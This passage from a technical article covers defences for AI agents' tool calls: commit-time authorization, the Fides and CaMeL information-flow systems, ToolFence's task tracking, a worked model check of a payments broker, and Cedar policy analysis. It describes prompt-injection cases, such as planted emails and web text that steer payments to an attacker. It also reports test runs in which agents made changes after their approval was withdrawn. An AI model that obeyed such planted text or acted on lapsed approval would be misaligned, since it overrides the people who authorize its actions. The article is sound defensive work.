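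The broker should also bind a type to each object in a way the agent can't change. It could give the agent a handle to a supplier's record instead of an account number, and accept only such handles for payments. It would then reject a payment call that used an account number from a stranger's email, just as a hardware security module that properly bound types to keys would refuse a PIN key in place of a transport key. Advance commitment, as in Sambrook and Sovio's keystore, goes further and binds the permission to the exact content of one document.

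Some flags must be irreversible. PKCS#11 devices could prevent a key from being used for both wrapping and decrypting only if callers could not switch either attribute off once it was set. Similarly, a broker has to mark any session that has read untrusted text and keep that mark for as long as the agent remembers the text. Flags that grant permission, by contrast, should lapse when the facts behind them change.

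Administering the broker and using it need separate roles, as in the safe configuration for cloud HSMs. A spending limit is useless if the agent can raise it, and so is a list of approved suppliers if the agent can add to it. The agent's credentials should not allow calls that change limits, lists or policies, even through another tool.

### Checking and acting in one step

To enforce a limit on spending or disclosure, a broker has to keep a running total and update it at the right moment. InfoQ (2026) describes an example from Dogwood, a policy system for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The limit is $5,000, and an agent starts three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, all three are allowed, because none has completed yet. If it adds up requested transfers instead, the third is refused.

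The broker should therefore check the total and reserve the money in a single atomic operation, which no other call can interrupt. ToolFence does the same for limits on how many times an agent may use a permission. It reserves a use before the call and returns it only if the call definitely did not take effect, so the use stays reserved if the outcome is unknown.

Approvals have the same problem. An agent may read an approval, prepare a request and submit it some time later, after the approver has changed their mind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, which checks the approval in the same atomic step that makes the change permanent. The service must have at least one complete justification for the change, with five parts:

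- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on, such as the version of a document, still hold.
- Any steps that had to come first are finished.
- The request matches the approved target, operation and content exactly.
- Nobody has cancelled the line of work the request belongs to.

In symbols, the rule is

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃ J ∈ C : Valid(x, J)

where x is the requested change together with the current state of the system, C is the set of available justifications, and Valid means that all five parts of J hold.

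The parts must all belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8, and the manager approves the change again but later withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, but only the second names the current version. A service that checked each part separately could combine the two and make a change to version 8 that no approval in force covers.

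Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, that let an agent product do something its approval did not cover. In 12, nothing had changed between approval and action. For example, the product displayed a command without some of its arguments, or ran an approved file transfer on a different machine. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

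A study of five models tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Each model worked on 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs that finished with an unauthorized change, out of 36 unless stated:

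| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable 5's totals are lower because its provider's filter refused many of the runs. The stronger models obeyed a notice almost every time, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. Some of the changes were impossible to detect without a signal, so carelessness does not explain all of the results in the first column. The service therefore has to do the checking, since an approver can always withdraw an approval after the agent last looked.

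An agent can still make progress on a task after a refusal. In a separate test, agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the result after someone had withdrawn permission without telling them. Without a check on the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published in all 12 runs. With commit-time authorization, they never did. In 11 of those 12 runs, they published instead to a test site, which their instructions allowed and for which they had separate approval.

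The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. The check is harder to arrange when one service holds the approvals and another makes the changes. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a reservation that works once, for one exact change, and soon expires. But an unused reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the approver changes their mind. Machine-checked proofs cover the rule, but they assume that every change goes through the check and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

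### Labels that follow the data

Commit-time authorization works only if someone has approved the action. For routine calls that nobody approves individually, a broker can instead track where the data came from, which is called information-flow control. Fides and CaMeL, both from 2025, are the best-known versions for agents.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's system Fides, which gives every piece of data one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either file is untrusted.

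Fides then applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. The salary summary in the earlier example would break the second rule if anyone on the distribution list lacked permission to read the spreadsheet.

But one email from a stranger makes the agent's whole conversation untrusted, and the first rule then blocks almost everything. Fides avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can still forward the email using that name. If the task calls for a summary, a second model, which has no tools, reads the email and puts its summary in another variable. An instruction hidden in the email could spoil the summary but could not make the agent call a tool.

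Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 planted instructions. With the rules on, none succeeded against Fides, or against an ordinary agent with labels. The two differed in how much work they could still do when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
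| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised Fides's travel score to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably lose less. Some of the loss is deliberate, though, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the first rule forbids.

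Fides also gives up some secrecy, because it does not track what an observer could infer from the agent's choices, as in the scheduling example.

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, extracts information from untrusted material. Instructions planted in that material can therefore change the values the program uses, but not the program itself. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

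Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its task performance comparable to an undefended agent's, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. Later measurements are less favourable. Using Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed 43.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 66.3% for an undefended agent, and took about 13 times as long. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. The results probably depend heavily on how well the model writes programs and how strict the policies are.

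CaMeL treats the user's own request as trusted, so it offers no protection if someone tricks the user into pasting a harmful one. Tallam and Miller add that timing and the number of repeated calls can still reveal secrets. Garby and colleagues point out that a program can also reveal a secret by what it doesn't do, and that code outside the tracked part can react to the monitor's refusals.

Their alternative is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and any exception must be explicit. They proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that without such an exception, information cannot flow against the labels, although whether a program finishes may still reveal something. The proof covers every program in the language, including those the model writes during the task. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as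 CaMeL did without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Tracking the state of a whole task

Labels describe data, but some rules concern progress through a task, such as paying an invoice only once and only after reading it. To enforce such rules, ToolFence keeps a record of the task. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the stage of the task at which the agent may use it, how many times it may do so, and where each argument may come from. An argument may have to match the user's request exactly, or come from a particular field of a particular document. The agent may freely choose only arguments that have no bearing on authority.

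A fixed program then checks each call against a Petri net, a model in which tokens sit in places and an action can occur only when the right tokens are present. Here the tokens represent the current stage, the unused permissions and the information gathered so far. A call goes ahead only if

right stage ∧ right tool ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0

Suppose the user asks for one payment of $100 to BillPay. The permission token records that name and amount and allows one use. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to pay Mallory instead, the program rejects the payment because the name doesn't match. The name Mallory is now part of the gathered information, which can never become a permission. A second payment to BillPay would also fail, because the first used up the token.

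Li and colleagues measured what each condition contributes, using 285 calls that they had labelled unauthorized:

| Conditions checked | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 254 |
| Tool and source of arguments | 231 |
| Tool, source and stage | 118 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 5 |

The guard allowed all 227 legitimate calls at every level. The large drops in the last two rows partly reflect the choice of test cases, because the researchers had added repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage. The five remaining failures came from a single task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so no check on the source of a value could catch the problem.

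On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Tasks took 1.63 times as long. ToolFence did much worse against attacks that spread their instructions over many records and become harmful only after several legitimate steps. These still succeeded in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

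The initial list of permissions often omits a step the task needs, so ToolFence lets another language model approve the missing permission. A patient attacker can exploit this by making a harmful step look necessary. But in one test without this option, the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 40.1% for an agent with no defence. ToolFence is therefore strongest when the user's request specifies the important details.

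### Checking a small broker

Each of these guards enforces a policy during use. A designer can also search for composite violations before deployment, with the methods that researchers developed for HSMs. An invented broker for a company's accounts office shows how. It offers an agent four calls:

- **Add** creates a supplier record with a bank account number. The record starts as unconfirmed.
- **Confirm** shows the record to a manager, who compares the account number with the supplier's contract. If they match, the broker marks the record as confirmed.
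- **Edit** corrects a detail in a record, such as the address or the account number.
- **Pay** sends money to the account in a confirmed record.

The designer first writes each call as a rule with conditions and effects. The Pay call, for example, requires the "confirmed" mark and sends money to whatever account the record contains. The designer then states the forbidden outcome, which here is that money goes to an account no manager has confirmed.

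The model must also include what the agent can do without the broker. This agent reads email, so it may know any account number that a stranger sends. The model uses G for the genuine account and S for the stranger's, and assumes that the manager confirms only G. If the agent could also answer messages from the manager's mailbox, the model would have to let the agent confirm S. The model needs only one record, because no call involves more than one.

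The search starts with no record and applies every call to every situation it reaches:

| Calls made | New situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Record with G, unconfirmed; record with S, unconfirmed |
| 2 | Record with G, confirmed |
| 3 | Record with S, confirmed |
| 4 | Money goes to S |

The forbidden trace is Add, Confirm, Edit, Pay. If the supplier already has a confirmed record, the last two calls are enough. Each call works as described, but the manager confirms an account number and the broker marks the whole record as confirmed.

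One repair is to make Edit remove the mark whenever it changes the account number. When the designer runs the search again, it reaches only the first three situations in the table, so no sequence of these four calls, however long, can send money to S.

Later the office asks for a fifth call, Merge, to combine duplicate records. Merge keeps the newer account number, and the combined record counts as confirmed if either of the old ones was. Because Merge acts on two records, the model now needs two. The earlier proof was correct for the original four calls, but a new search that includes Merge finds that an agent can add a record that duplicates a confirmed supplier but has account S, merge the two records and pay.

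Changing Merge as well would stop this sequence, but a new call could later cause the same problem. It would be better for the broker to store the account number that the manager confirmed, instead of a mark. Only Confirm can write this number, and Pay refuses unless it matches the account number in the record. Edit and Merge can then change records in any way, because neither can create a confirmed number that no manager approved. Any later call that can't create one is also safe in this respect.

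Such a check can also mislead. Suppose the agent in the example merges the records of two genuine suppliers, a landlord and a cleaning company. Money for the landlord may then go to the cleaner's account, which a manager did confirm. The search reports nothing, because the designer forbade payments to unconfirmed accounts but forgot to forbid payments to the wrong supplier. The policy should have allowed payment only to an account that a manager had confirmed for the supplier owed the money.

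People often can't state a policy fully in advance, and more detailed rules don't remove the problem. *SPA* (2026) notes that when an information-flow system has a separate policy for each tool, its guarantee depends on every one of those policies being correct and complete. A designer can still benefit from a search without a complete policy, because the search can check for each forbidden outcome separately, and each result is useful even if someone thinks of another outcome later. It also helps to list the situations the broker can reach and have someone who knows the office read the list, as Bond and Anderson did with the Visa module.

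Models also omit details. The model above treats Pay as a single step, but real software may compare the numbers and then contact the bank. If an Edit arrives in between, the money could go to S. The designer can find this flaw by splitting Pay into two steps in the model, and fix it by making the real call atomic. As with the PKCS#11 tokens, someone also has to test the running broker.

### Analysing a deployed policy language

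Some companies already use formal analysis on the rules that govern agents' calls. AWS created Cedar, a language for such rules. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each Cedar rule permits or forbids a kind of action by certain users on certain resources, and may add conditions. AWS also uses Cedar in a gateway between agents and their tools. AWS says the gateway checks every request against the rules before the agent can use a tool.

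Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a program to analyze every possible request. The Cedar Analysis tool translates the rules into mathematical formulas, and AWS has proved the translation correct. An operator can use it to check whether a change to the rules would grant any new permission, or whether a new rule would block everything. Operators can also write a policy in plain English and have a language model draft the Cedar rules. Automated reasoning then looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

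This is an advance over reading rules by eye, but it only answers questions about single requests. For the accounts broker, Cedar Analysis could prove that the rules permit Pay only for confirmed records, but that was already true of the original broker, and the stranger still got the money. Cedar is stateless, meaning it decides each request without using any record of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) names this as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions.

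Another program can keep the history and pass the relevant facts to Cedar. Santos-Grueiro reproduced 30 test decisions about commit-time authorization this way. However, that program must supply correct facts, and the service must still make the check and the change in one step. Dogwood instead lets the rules refer to earlier events, but InfoQ reports that the analysis tools do not support such rules and that decisions can take longer as the log grows.

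An operator therefore has to choose between rules that depend on earlier events and rules that Cedar's tools can analyse. A sensible compromise is to keep as many rules as possible stateless and put the few that need history, such as confirmations and spending totals, into a small separate model like the one for the accounts broker.

### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions can make an agent much less useful, as the figures for Fides and CaMeL show. Part of this loss comes from label creep, in which sensitive labels spread from one piece of data to everything the agent does afterwards. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that share a task. They counted the tool calls that introduced sensitive information or ran after an agent had received some.

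Sensitive labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so someone has to decide when a label may be removed. Administrators should make that decision, not the agent, because removing a label is as powerful as changing the policy.

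Guards also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026), an information-flow system for web-browsing agents, raised the estimated cost of a task from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model.

Some controls, however, make agents more useful. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned the written policies of three customer service departments into step-by-step maps. A second language model followed each conversation on the map and told the agent which required step came next. The share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average. In telecoms support, where more than half of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, it rose from 19% to 61%. A check on each risky call raised the telecoms figure by only one percentage point, because it came too late to correct a missed step. An agent can still ignore this guidance, so it has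 to supplement a broker's firm refusals.

Operators can also reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records which approvals depend on which facts. If a user books flights for two passengers and then changes the date for one, only that passenger's approvals lapse. If the new fare is $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the agent asks only about that fare. In tests with three models on airline and shopping tasks, this method made the agents' actions safer and helped them complete more tasks.
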